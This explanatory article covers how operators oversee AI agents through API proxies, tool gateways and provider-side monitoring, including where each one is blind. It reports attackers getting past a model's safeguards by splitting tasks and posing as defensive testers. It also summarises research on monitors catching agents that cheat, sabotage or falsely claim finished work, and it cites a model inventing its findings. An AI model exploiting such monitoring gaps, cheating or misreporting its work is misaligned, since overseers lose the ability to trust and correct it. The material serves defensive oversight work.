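# What oversight at an AI agent's API boundary can and cannot achieve

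## How an agent calls a model, and where a proxy can stand

An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it act in repeated steps, for instance by reading files, running commands or querying a database. The model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The software, called the harness, runs elsewhere, often on a developer's laptop or in a company's cloud account. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. The harness and model communicate over an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The API boundary is the point where requests leave the harness and responses come back. An API proxy is a program at that boundary that relays the traffic. Because each message passes through the proxy, the proxy can also record it, alter it or refuse to forward it.

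The API boundary is a convenient place to supervise agents because instructions from a remote model reach the harness there in a structured form that a program can parse, and an operator can usually insert a proxy by changing one setting. But the harness then carries out those instructions on another machine, where a single short command can start a program that does many things not stated in the command. This difference between the instructions and the resulting actions explains most of what an API proxy can and cannot achieve.

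### The agent loop

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software layer between a model and its environment. The layer is necessary because a language model only produces output. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own.

The loop starts when a user sets a task. The harness assembles a request from its standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The provider runs the model on this request. If the model returns a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, the harness performs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends a new request. This repeats until the model returns only text, which ends the turn. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex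 agent loop*, notes that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

Here is the first request from a coding agent whose user wants it to fix a broken build (the automated process that compiles a program and, in many projects, tests it). The format is simplified from the one in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*.

```json
{
  "model": "example-model",
  "tools": [
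    {
      "name": "run_command",
      "description": "Run a shell command and return its output",
      "input_schema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "command": { "type": "string" } }
      }
    }
  ],
  "messages": [
    { "role": "user", "content": "The build fails. Repair it." }
  ]
}
```

And the response:

```json
{
  "role": "assistant",
  "stop_reason": "tool_use",
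  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "I'll run the build to find the error." },
    {
      "type": "tool_use",
      "id": "call_01",
      "name": "run_command",
      "input": { "command": "make build" }
    }
  ]
}
```

When this response arrives, `make build` has not yet run on the developer's machine. The `stop_reason` field indicates that the model has requested a tool call. The harness runs the command and puts the output in its next request, in a `tool_result` block with the identifier `call_01`, which links the result to the call. A proxy at the API boundary therefore receives the command before it runs and the output afterwards, but it cannot observe the run itself.

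Harnesses differ in how much of the conversation they include in each request. In January 2026, Bolin wrote that Codex sent the whole history with every request, which is wasteful but gives a proxy the full context each time. In April, Yu and Nathan (2026) reported in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that Codex had moved most of this traffic to a persistent connection. According to OpenAI, a harness using such a connection continues a conversation by sending only the new items and the identifier of the previous response, while the provider's servers hold the rest in memory. A proxy then has to keep its own copy of any earlier steps its rules depend on.

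Some tools do not follow the loop. Anthropic offers versions of web search, web page retrieval and code execution that run on its own servers, and one request from the harness may trigger several searches before a response comes back. The response lists what ran and what it returned, but by then the operation is normally complete. To prevent it, a proxy must remove the tool from the list in the request.

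### Four places for a control

Vendors use the word "gateway" for controls at more than one point around this loop, which makes product descriptions hard to compare.

To use an API proxy, the operator sets the harness's base URL, the address to which it sends model requests, to the address of the operator's own proxy. The proxy then forwards each request to the provider. Anthropic calls this arrangement a gateway in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, and describes two separate credentials. Each developer holds one that identifies them to the proxy, and the proxy holds another for the company's account with the provider. The harness behaves much as before. According to Anthropic, Claude Code with a changed base URL treats the proxy as the Claude API and cannot detect which provider is behind it.

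Encryption is no obstacle in this position, because the harness's encrypted connection ends at the proxy and a second one begins. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) spells out the consequence: the prompt, the response and every tool input and output exist as plain text inside the proxy while it handles a request. (Some models also produce reasoning that reaches the harness only as a summary or in encrypted form, and a proxy cannot read more of it than the harness can.)

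Operators install API proxies mostly for reasons that have little to do with supervising agents. The benefits Anthropic lists are central custody of the provider key, usage figures for each developer, budgets and rate limits, an audit log, and the freedom to switch providers. PayPal had similar motives. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems it had when each of its applications connected directly to each vendor: long-lived keys spread through the company with no central place to revoke them, nobody could set a budget across the organisation, and every team logged and protected data in its own way. By September 2026 PayPal's proxy served more than 12,000 developers and carried roughly 200 billion tokens a day to more than 100 models. In a benchmark with a simulated provider, it added a median of 4 milliseconds per request.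 For some uses it also searches prompts for personal and payment data, then blocks the request, masks the data or substitutes realistic stand-ins before anything reaches an outside provider. If a company like this decides to supervise its agents, it already has a suitable proxy running.

The base URL is only a setting, though, and a developer could change it back. Anthropic lets administrators set it in a managed file that overrides the developer's own settings, and recent versions of Claude Code can refuse any session that points elsewhere. These controls apply only to Claude Code, not to other programs on the same machine that call a model themselves.

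A network proxy sits where traffic leaves the company's network, and a network or security team usually runs it to apply one set of rules to all web traffic. With Claude Code, it sits between the harness and every server the harness contacts, including the API proxy if there is one. It covers more than the API boundary because it can also catch connections from programs that never call a model. However, TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, hides the contents of that traffic unless the proxy decrypts it in transit. According to Anthropic, this decryption works with Claude Code once the machine trusts the proxy's root certificate.

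The tool gateway sits on the other side of the harness, between it and the servers that offer tools. Most of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting harnesses to tools. *Designing agentgateway* (Lin, 2026) gives the usual reason for having a gateway. A company may have separate MCP servers for searching documents, creating tickets, deploying software and querying databases, and without a gateway each team has to set up authentication, audit logs and rate limits for its own servers. PayPal's tool gateway handles more than 100 internal MCP servers with over 2,000 tools, according to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026). The July 2026 version of MCP copies the name of the requested tool into an HTTP header, so that, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, a gateway can apply a rule without reading the body of the message.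 *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft standard from August, notes that no specification yet sets requirements for how such gateways should behave.

Some products, including Lin's agentgateway, carry both model and tool traffic, but the two streams have different contents. Model traffic includes the model's request for any tool the harness offers, while tool traffic includes only calls sent to a tool server. A coding harness normally executes shell commands itself, so they don't appear in tool traffic.

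The last place to check requests is the provider's own servers. They receive every request to the provider's models, whether or not it came through a proxy, and the provider checks it for its own purposes. Yu and Nathan mention classifiers in OpenAI's API that flag conversations for safety. Some providers also check tool use. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, cite Microsoft Foundry, whose agent service applies guardrails both when the model calls a tool and when the tool responds. But the provider lacks the operator's knowledge. It can recognise a request for help with malware, but it has no list of the operator's customers and no reason to know which internal database is confidential.

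### Recording, alerting and blocking

A control in any of these positions can record messages, alert on them or block them. To record, it copies a message and lets it pass. To alert, it also notifies a person or another system, but still lets the message pass. To block, it must hold each message until it has checked it, and forward only the messages it allows.

PayPal's proxy does several of these at once. One component receives a mirrored copy of requests and responses and computes statistics from them without keeping the text. If it breaks, traffic continues. A second component holds each request while it checks who is calling, which model they want and how much they have spent. If this component breaks, the proxy rejects the request. By default, responses stream back to the caller without waiting for the second component, because delaying every fragment of text would slow the whole service.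 Tool calls travel in these responses, so the proxy notes which tools a model invoked but makes no policy decision before the calls reach the harness. A proxy that blocks some things may only record others, so for an agent it matters whether the proxy holds tool calls.

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, a system Shaw designed that can check actions inside the harness, at a tool gateway or on the network. In "observe" mode, Oathpost evaluates the policy and records a verdict, but the action always goes ahead. In "enforce" mode, the action goes ahead only if the verdict is to allow it. A separate setting determines what happens when no verdict is available, for example because the decision service is down. A fail-closed control then refuses the action, and a fail-open control lets it through. By default, Oathpost fails open and raises an alert, so even in enforce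 mode it stops enforcing during an outage. Shaw also found that, even without an outage, the component attached to the coding agent never queried the decision service when a tool call contained an integer of 2^53 or more. In fail-open sessions nothing stopped the call, and the only trace was a higher count of missing records.

Operators still have a good reason to begin with recording, because a faulty blocking rule at a shared proxy can stop work across a whole company. Sasidharan and colleagues therefore run new budget rules in "shadow mode", where the proxy works out what each rule would have done but blocks nobody. Once a rule is enforced, users typically get a warning at 90 per cent of their allowance before being blocked at 100. This gradual approach suits budgets because overspending by a few dollars does little harm, but an alert cannot bring back data that has left the company.

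### A failing build

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build. The developer's company is the operator. The harness runs on a machine inside the company network, an API proxy relays its model traffic, and an outside provider runs the model. The company does not allow customer data to leave its network.

The agent runs the build, reads the error, then writes and runs a short script, `check_build.py`, which calls the project's existing test suite. The suite's reporting feature uploads the details of every failed test to an outside service, and one of the tests uses a real customer record that somebody copied in long ago. The agent has read neither the reporting configuration nor the test data. That test fails, and the suite uploads the customer record in its report. Nobody intended this, and the model's instructions were reasonable for the task.

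| Step | Crosses the API boundary? |
|---|---|
| The harness sends the developer's request and the list of tools | Yes |
| The model returns a tool call to run the build | Yes |
| The harness runs the build | No |
| The harness sends the error output to the model | Yes |
| The model returns a tool call to write `check_build.py`, with the script's text as an argument | Yes |
| The harness saves the script to disk and confirms this to the model | Only the confirmation |
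| The model returns a tool call to run `python check_build.py` | Yes |
| The harness starts the script, which starts the test suite | No |
| The test suite reads the customer record and uploads its report to the outside service | No |
| The harness sends the script's printed output to the model | Yes |

The API proxy had the full text of the script and the exact command before anything ran, but neither contained the customer record or the address of the outside service. The test suite made the upload to that service over a separate connection, and a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it stands, as Toyoda and colleagues put it. The provider received the same messages as the API proxy, so it was no better placed to detect the upload. A tool gateway would have had nothing to check, because the harness ran the command itself. A network proxy could have caught the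 upload if the test suite's connection went through it and it could either read the contents or block the destination.

Suppose the test suite in the example also prints the failed record to the screen. The harness then copies that output, including the customer record, into its next request to the provider, which is also outside the company network. That request has to cross the API boundary, so a proxy that searches requests for customer data, as PayPal's does for some uses, might stop it. The test run would then break the same rule twice with the same record, and the API proxy could prevent only the leak to the provider.

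## What model traffic shows, and to whom

An operator's API proxy and the provider's servers handle the same requests and responses, but the provider can see more. The proxy can read whatever the harness and the provider put into those messages as plain text. The provider can also read the model's full reasoning (the text a model produces for itself before it answers or calls a tool) and anything its own servers store or run. Neither can look directly at the machine where the agent acts. Several recent API features move parts of an agent's work onto the provider's servers, which leaves the proxy with less to read.

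### What the proxy can read

The proxy receives the most information, a nearly complete transcript, when the harness runs on the operator's machine, keeps the conversation itself and resends it with every request.

| Item | What the proxy learns from it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool list | The agent's general orders and the tools it can ask for | Harness |
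| Resent history | What the user, the model and the tools have contributed so far | Harness |
| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments, before the harness acts on them | Model |
| Tool result | The output that the harness attributes to the tool | Harness |
| Agent identifier | Which agent sent the request | Harness |
| Token counts | How much text the model read and produced | Provider |

When a harness starts sub-agents to handle parts of a task, their requests reach the proxy mixed together. The proxy can use agent identifiers to sort them by agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code generates a new identifier for every sub-agent, while the named members of an agent team keep theirs when they reconnect. These identifiers do not identify a person or a device, so the proxy has to rely on the developer's credential to find out who is behind an agent.

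Claude Code can also report which tools it ran and how long each took, in milliseconds. It leaves this out by default when the base URL points to a proxy, because a proxy that rejects unfamiliar headers would make the request fail. The list holds at most 32 entries. Some kinds of request never carry it, so a missing list does not mean that no tools ran. Claude Code also bypasses the proxy for two small checks, contacting Anthropic's servers directly to find out whether its fast mode is available and whether a web domain is safe to fetch from.

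### Tool results are testimony

The harness writes most of what the proxy reads, including the tool results. The proxy can match a result to an earlier tool call by its identifier, but it cannot check whether the command ran or whether the result contains everything the command printed.

In a sample program from OpenAI's developer documentation, for example, the model calls a tool named `get_proposal` to look up two business proposals, and the program answers from two short records in its own source code. If it had queried a company database instead, the message to the model would have had the same form, so somebody reading only the traffic could not tell where the records came from.

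A tool result is therefore the harness's report of what happened, which the proxy did not observe itself. The report can be wrong by accident. A test suite might print "0 failures" because it skipped the tests, or a harness might cut a long output short and lose the line with the error. The model may then misread the result and tell the user the work is finished. The tool timings in Claude Code's headers have the same weakness, since they also come from the harness.

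An operator that installed the harness and controls its settings usually has good reason to believe these reports. The reports are also often enough for the proxy's purpose, such as searching tool results for customer data on its way to the provider. But to verify whether the agent deleted a file or sent an email, the operator needs a record from the file system or the email service.

### Summarised and encrypted reasoning

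An agent's reasoning can reveal why it is about to run a command, which is often unclear from the command alone. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. The "summarized" setting gives the customer a summary written by a different model. The "omitted" setting, the default on most recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, returns an empty reasoning field. A beta setting called "updates" also leaves the reasoning empty, but returns short progress notes that some models write between tool calls for the person watching. The guide's example is a note that a retry never refreshes an expired token and that the model is now editing `auth.py` to fix this.

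Whatever the setting, the response also carries the full reasoning in encrypted form. The harness returns this copy unchanged with the tool result, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so the model can continue where it stopped. The full reasoning therefore passes through the API proxy at least twice per tool call, and the proxy can store it but not read it. The proxy also cannot substitute its own text, because the API ignores anything in the empty field and may reject a request if earlier parts of the conversation have changed.

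The proxy can still measure how much the model reasoned. Anthropic bills for every reasoning token whether or not it returns any of the reasoning text, so a long stretch of hidden reasoning before a short command shows up in the usage figures. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer doesn't reliably get around the restriction, because on several models the API may refuse the request and label it "reasoning_extraction".

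OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its API reference *WebSocket events* lists an option that adds an encrypted version of the reasoning to the response. This option lets a harness continue a conversation with the model's earlier reasoning intact, even when OpenAI stores nothing between requests.

When an operator uses Claude, one setting in the request determines whether the response contains a summary of the reasoning or an empty field. For the proxy to check even that summary, the operator has to make sure the harness requests it.

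### Work that moves to the provider's servers

The encrypted fields cross the API boundary, but some material may never cross it when the provider stores the conversation, runs the tools or manages the sub-agents.

Stored conversations are the simplest case. Besides the persistent connections that Codex uses, OpenAI lets a client include a stored conversation in a request by sending its identifier. The API places the earlier items before the new input and saves the new items afterwards, so the proxy might receive only one sentence and an identifier. Requests can refer to uploaded files and images in the same way. The proxy's records can't fill the gap if another program started the conversation or uploaded the file without going through the proxy. OpenAI's servers can also condense a conversation once it passes a set length. After that, even a complete copy at the proxy won't match the text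 the model uses.

Provider-hosted tools leave less of a record in model traffic than tools the harness runs. Unless the request specifies otherwise, a response from OpenAI's API leaves out the list of sources behind a web search, the passages a file search found and the output of code that ran in OpenAI's container. The request can also name a remote MCP server and supply an access token for it. OpenAI's servers then call that server directly, bypassing any tool gateway beside the harness. By default, each call needs approval, so the harness and the proxy can see it first, but the request can waive approval for some or all tools.

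With hosted tools, a proxy may receive little about what ran, so its best information is often the configuration in the request. That configuration sets whether calls to an MCP server need approval, which domains a web search may use, and whether the code container has network access. The proxy can read all of this before anything runs.

Hosted sub-agents also hide the conversation between agents. In a beta feature of OpenAI's API, one request can start a main agent that creates sub-agents on OpenAI's servers, which can create more of their own. By default, up to three sub-agents can be active at once, with no fixed limit on their total number or how deeply they can be nested. The response shows that the main agent started a sub-agent, but the task it assigned and the messages between agents are encrypted. This mode doesn't support reasoning summaries or the usual setting that caps the number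 of tool calls.

The operator's own tools still work as before. When a sub-agent calls one, the API returns an ordinary tool call labelled with that agent's name, such as `/root/reviewer/tester`, and the operator's program has to run it and send back the result. A proxy can therefore still check every action the sub-agents request on the operator's machine, but it lacks the context for those requests. For example, it might receive a request to read a payroll file without being able to read the task that led to it.

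OpenAI's Agents API goes furthest, because OpenAI runs the harness too. According to OpenAI's *Agents API*, the operator's application sends a task and receives events, while OpenAI manages the session and the Codex harness. The API boundary is therefore inside OpenAI's systems, and the operator's proxy is one step further out. The events include records of the commands the agent ran, which OpenAI says contain the working directory, the exit code and the output where available. These records are again testimony, this time from the provider's harness to the operator. An operator that supplies the machine the agent works on can compare them with what happened there. If OpenAI supplies the machine, the operator has much less to check them against.

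### What the provider can see

The provider has most of the information the proxy lacks. It can read the raw reasoning and the messages between hosted sub-agents, and it runs the hosted tools itself. It also receives traffic from all its customers, so it can notice when several accounts are each doing part of the same task.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why this wider view matters. The most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so Anthropic considers it insufficient to analyse each interaction separately and then discard the data. Some of the misuse it has seen involved business customers' stolen credentials. If a thief uses a stolen provider key from outside the victim's network, the traffic doesn't pass through the victim's proxy, and the provider may be the only party with a record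 of it.

Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a group that used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked harmless individually, and told the model that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive testing. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected.

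The monitoring gave Anthropic enough detail to reconstruct how the attackers worked, but it did not stop a small number of intrusions from succeeding. The conversations were also an unreliable record of what the attackers achieved, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. Like the proxy, the provider cannot confirm from the traffic what happened on the other machine. Raw reasoning does not remove this difficulty. In the failing-build example, it would have contained no warning of the upload, because the agent had never read the configuration that caused it.

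Providers also monitor agents they run themselves. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

### What zero data retention takes away

A provider can connect requests only if it keeps them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Many businesses do not want a provider to hold such material, so they negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider deletes prompts and responses after processing them.

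Some checking continues under these contracts. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety systems for such customers evaluate each interaction individually. They can catch a request that is plainly harmful by itself but cannot connect one request with an earlier one. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, the questions might point to a planned attack.

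Anthropic responded to this problem by restricting zero retention for its strongest models. *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their successors, on every platform that offers them. The company expected customers to dislike this but considered retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", according to Axios. It has since softened the rule by letting eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention until its replacement system is ready for them.

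That replacement resembles the design OpenAI previewed in August 2026. In both, the customer can keep the data on infrastructure it controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. Under its design, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and its staff cannot read the content. Anthropic's design sends flags directly to the customer, whose staff can review them without anyone at Anthropic looking at the data.

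If these systems work as described, they could also help with the blind spot on the customer's machine. The operator would receive the flag and could compare the suspicious conversation with its own records of what the agent's machine did at the time. Zero retention binds only the provider, so an operator can keep its proxy's logs for as long as it likes, though they would still lack the raw reasoning. OpenAI does not offer zero retention on the Agents API, even when the agent works on the customer's own machine, so customers who need it can't use that API.

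### How much reasoning adds to a monitor

The loss of raw reasoning would matter little if the actions alone were enough to recognise misbehaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They gave a second model, the monitor, part or all of an agent's record and asked it to judge some property of the agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent had cheated. The monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, received only the reasoning, only the actions (the tool calls, their results and the final answer), or everything.

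They scored each monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The score is the true positive rate, which is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, multiplied by the true negative rate, which is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is zero. If both rates are 0.99, the score is about 0.98, however rare the misbehaviour is. Unlike accuracy, the score can therefore be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

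The tests came in three types. In the first, the outcome shows what the agent did. In one such test, the agent gets a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly, so it must have cheated if its program passes the task's checks. Another gives the agent a realistic task in OpenAI's own code along with a malicious side task, and the monitor has to notice the sabotage without seeing the instruction to commit it. The second type uses mathematics and physics problems with a small set of known solutions, and tests whether the monitor can find one of them in the record of a correct answer.

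The third type changes something in the agent's input and tests whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. The true positive rate needs an adjustment here because nobody knows which individual answers the change caused. Suppose a model picks option D on a multiple-choice question 25 per cent of the time without a hint, and 85 per cent of the time with a hint that D is correct. If the hint only ever makes D more likely, it must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71 per cent of the D answers given with the hint. The monitor therefore gets full marks for its true positive rate if it attributes at least that share of them to the hint.

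Guan and colleagues found that monitors given only the actions had middling scores. Monitors given only the reasoning, without tool calls or final answers, did significantly better, and monitors given everything did best. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. With only actions or short reasoning, scores were generally low enough that a monitor might not reliably detect harmful behaviour.

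An API proxy that receives an empty reasoning field is close to the monitor that sees only actions. A proxy that receives a summary is probably somewhere between that monitor and the one that sees everything, but the study does not establish where, because its monitors read raw reasoning. It left out the Claude 4 models and Gemini 2.5 and 3 because their APIs return only summaries. It is still an open question how well summaries preserve the signs of misbehaviour, and the answer is important for anyone who plans to monitor agents from a proxy.

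*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, corrected some of the measurements. Tests of the third type had compared 30 samples with the change and 30 without. When the change has no real effect, chance alone still produces a positive difference about half the time. The original method kept all of those cases and penalised monitors for failing to find an influence that did not exist. The new method uses 60 per cent of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to score the monitor. In a test of whether models deliberately underperform, monitoring had appeared to get worse late in training under the original method. The new method left too few valid cases at that stage to report a score, so the apparent decline was mostly noise.

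The usual objection to relying on a model's reasoning is that it may not reflect what drives the model. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a paper from October 2026, cites earlier evidence that reasoning can leave out real influences on a decision, justify the decision afterwards, or fail to mention that the model is cheating. Guan and colleagues reply that a monitor does not need a complete account, only enough to predict the behaviour in question. For example, a model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that knows the answer can still follow the working.

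That reply is convincing when the monitor can infer the missing step, but a missing intention is harder to infer. In one group of tests in the original study, tools failed or essential information was missing, and the agent counted as misbehaving if it pretended to have done the work. Guan and colleagues found cases there that the monitor could not detect, and suggest that such a lie is simple enough to need no reasoning. Seeing the reasoning is likely to help a monitor most with misbehaviour that takes planning, and less with a short false statement.

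Even when the reasoning contains the relevant information, a monitor may miss it. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested whether monitors could detect from the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, that it was about to leak a secret. The test covered 1,995 model calls and hid the secret wherever it appeared in the reasoning, so that a monitor could not simply search for it. Each monitor was scored on how well it ranked leaking calls above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models that read the reasoning as text scored 0.60 and 0.36. A probe, a small classifier that normally works on a model's internal activations, scored 0.93 on the same stretch of reasoning. The test used only two text monitors and one small model, so stronger monitors might do better. But the result suggests that an operator who can read the reasoning would still lack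 information the provider could use, because running a probe on activations requires access to the model's internals.

Training can also make reasoning more informative. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* substantially restored monitoring for models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, for instance because training had compressed it. An operator that calls a closed model through an API must rely on the provider to apply this method or a probe.

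## How a proxy inspects and stops a tool call

To stop a tool call, an API proxy must hold it back from the harness while checking it, because the proxy can't intervene once the harness has the call. The check can take less than a millisecond. Holding the call without breaking the connection is harder, and so is refusing it without altering the conversation in a way the provider rejects.

A blocking proxy handles each response in roughly this order:

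1. It passes text to the harness as it arrives, but holds back any tool call.
2. When the call is complete, it joins the fragments and parses the arguments.
3. It applies fixed rules to the tool's name and arguments.
4. If the rules don't settle the matter, it may ask a second model or a person.
5. It forwards the call, removes it or replaces it, and records the decision.
6. If it refused the call, it tells the agent, so that the model can try something else.

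### Assembling the call

Providers usually stream a response, sending it in fragments while the model is still writing. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* gives the example of a call to a tool named `get_weather`. The stream first gives the tool's name with an empty set of arguments, and then the arguments arrive in pieces:

```
{"location":
 "San
 Francisc
o,
 CA"}
```

One event marks the end of the call, and a later one gives the reason the model stopped. The proxy can parse the arguments only when the call ends. Applying a rule to an unfinished command can also give the wrong result. For example, `rm -r build` usually deletes only a project's compiled files, but the next fragment might add a second folder.

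Sometimes the arguments are still unreadable when the call ends, for example because the response reached its length limit halfway through an argument. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* also describes an option that sends arguments sooner by skipping the provider's check that they are valid JSON, the text format tool calls use. Claude Code leaves this option off by default when it connects through a proxy.

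Some models don't put their tool calls in the structured field meant for them. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, tested a proxy called AgentWarden with several models, one of which wrote its calls as XML inside its ordinary reply. AgentWarden needed a separate parser for this model, because a proxy that checked only the structured field would have forwarded the calls as harmless text.

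### Holding the call without stalling the harness

Anthropic warns that Claude Code stalls if a gateway takes the simplest approach, which is to wait for the whole response, check it and then forward it. Claude Code reads the stream as it arrives and aborts if no bytes reach it for longer than a set time. While the model reasons at length, the only bytes may be "pings", small events that keep the connection alive, so a proxy that holds these back can trigger the timeout. A proxy also cannot block a call by cutting the stream short, because Claude Code treats that as a dropped connection and may send the request again.

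A proxy can avoid most of this trouble by holding only the tool calls. It passes text and pings straight through, and holds the fragments of a call until the call is complete and has passed the check. If the check takes longer than the rest of the provider's stream, the proxy has to send its own pings. The check is the only delay for the agent, because the harness couldn't run an incomplete call anyway. But the user can no longer watch a long argument, such as the text of a new file, as the model writes it.

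When a response contains several tool calls, the proxy can release each one as soon as it passes inspection or hold them all until the response ends. Holding them all is slower, but it lets the proxy catch calls that are harmful only in combination.

PayPal's proxy doesn't hold tool calls, to avoid delaying every fragment of a response, and Sasidharan and colleagues note that a single response can contain thousands of fragments. Their objection applies much less to a proxy that judges complete tool calls, because it would need to consult a separate program only once per call. PayPal plans to extend the same entry point to tool calls and autonomous agents.

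### Fixed rules

AgentWarden sits between OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness, and the server that runs the model. Its rules block some tools outright, including the one that runs shell commands and the one that starts sub-agents. For other tools, the rules check the arguments for dangerous patterns, such as the location of stored credentials. They also check for phrases typical of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. The rules take about 0.1 milliseconds per call.

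A ban on a whole tool catches every call to it, but it also stops all legitimate use. In the failing-build example, it would refuse the agent's first command, `make build`. Operators whose agents need a shell must therefore write rules about the contents of commands, which is much harder because there are many ways to write the same command. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) found that a list of 50 simple patterns missed 88.4 per cent of the actions it should have blocked. Yang's own system first rewrites each command into plainer equivalents, without running anything, and then applies 170 rules to all of them. On a test set of 630 cases, including about 95 disguised commands, the system missed 6.4 per cent of the actions it should have blocked, compared with 15.7 per cent without the rewriting.

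Dangerous text can also be deep inside an argument that contains nested lists. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that collects all the text down to 32 levels, then checks it against 22 patterns. The system hooks into the client library that the agent uses to call the model, so it checks each tool call on the agent's own machine and consults a decision server before the call runs. An API proxy receives the same tool names and arguments, so it could apply the same patterns.

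Another approach is to hide forbidden tools from the model. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built a tool gateway that lists only the tools an agent's role permits. It checks permission again when a call arrives, in case the model calls a tool that wasn't listed. Uppala wrote 200 tasks designed to lead a model to use a forbidden tool. In one, a user claims to be the chief financial officer and orders an analytics agent to issue a $5,000 refund. With all the tools visible and no guidance, three models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5 to 68.5 per cent of tasks. The range fell to 4 to 37 per cent when the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade the rest, and to zero with the gateway.

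That zero follows from the design, so it should hold for any model as long as the gateway has the right roles and tool labels. The figures for prompting probably understate how well it works, because the test forced the models to call a tool every time. In a separate test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. Guided only by the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99 per cent of cases, but the two smaller models did so in only 13 and 35 per cent.

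An API proxy can copy this method by removing tools from the list in each request. The method doesn't help with a tool the agent needs for legitimate work, such as a shell, because the proxy still has to tell good calls from bad ones.

### Asking a model or a person

AgentWarden sends most calls that pass its rules to a second model, which takes about 800 milliseconds to judge each one. It skips this step for a few tools it treats as safe, such as the one that reads files. The judge is a small open-weight model that Sidik and Rokach trained on 273 labelled calls, about 95 per cent of which were calls to block. With so few harmless examples in its training, it blocked calls too readily, stopping about 22 harmless attempts to write files, mostly scripts for a web server. Sidik and Rokach estimate that a production version would need a balanced set of at least 2,000 to 5,000 examples.

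Yang compared rules alone with rules plus a judge on the same 300 cases. The judge, a large general-purpose model, reviewed everything the rules had not blocked, and the stricter of the two verdicts applied.

| | Rules alone | Rules and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the actions to block | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| False alarms, of the harmless actions | 2.3% | 9.0% |
| Median delay | 1.7 ms | 1,461 ms |

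The judge caught most of what the rules had missed, but false alarms almost quadrupled. Many of the new ones were for routine commands, such as copying files to a staging server (used to test software before release). The judge had no information about which servers were safe, but an operator could supply that in its instructions. False alarms also rose partly because Yang always applied the stricter of the two verdicts, so the judge could add alarms but never cancel one the rules had raised. In a pilot, Yang consulted the judge only when the rules gave no clear verdict. This kept about 80 per cent of the reduction in missed actions, with about 30 per cent of the increase in false alarms.

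Aegis passes its highest-risk calls to a person, who sees the tool's name, its arguments and the reasons the call was flagged. The agent stops completely while it waits, checking for an answer every two seconds for up to five minutes. A proxy that did the same would have to send pings throughout to keep the stream open.

### Telling the agent, and the cost of editing

AgentWarden removes a blocked call from the response and inserts a one-sentence notice of the removal. This is easy to build, but the agent may stop, since a response with no tool calls normally ends the turn. The model gets the notice only with the next request, where it appears as part of the model's own earlier reply.

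The proxy could instead replace the blocked command with a harmless one that prints the refusal. The harness would run this command and return its output, and the model could then try another approach within the same turn. But the conversation would contain a command the model never wrote. A hook inside the harness can avoid both problems by leaving the call in place and returning an error as its result. Anthropic's API has a dedicated field for marking such errors.

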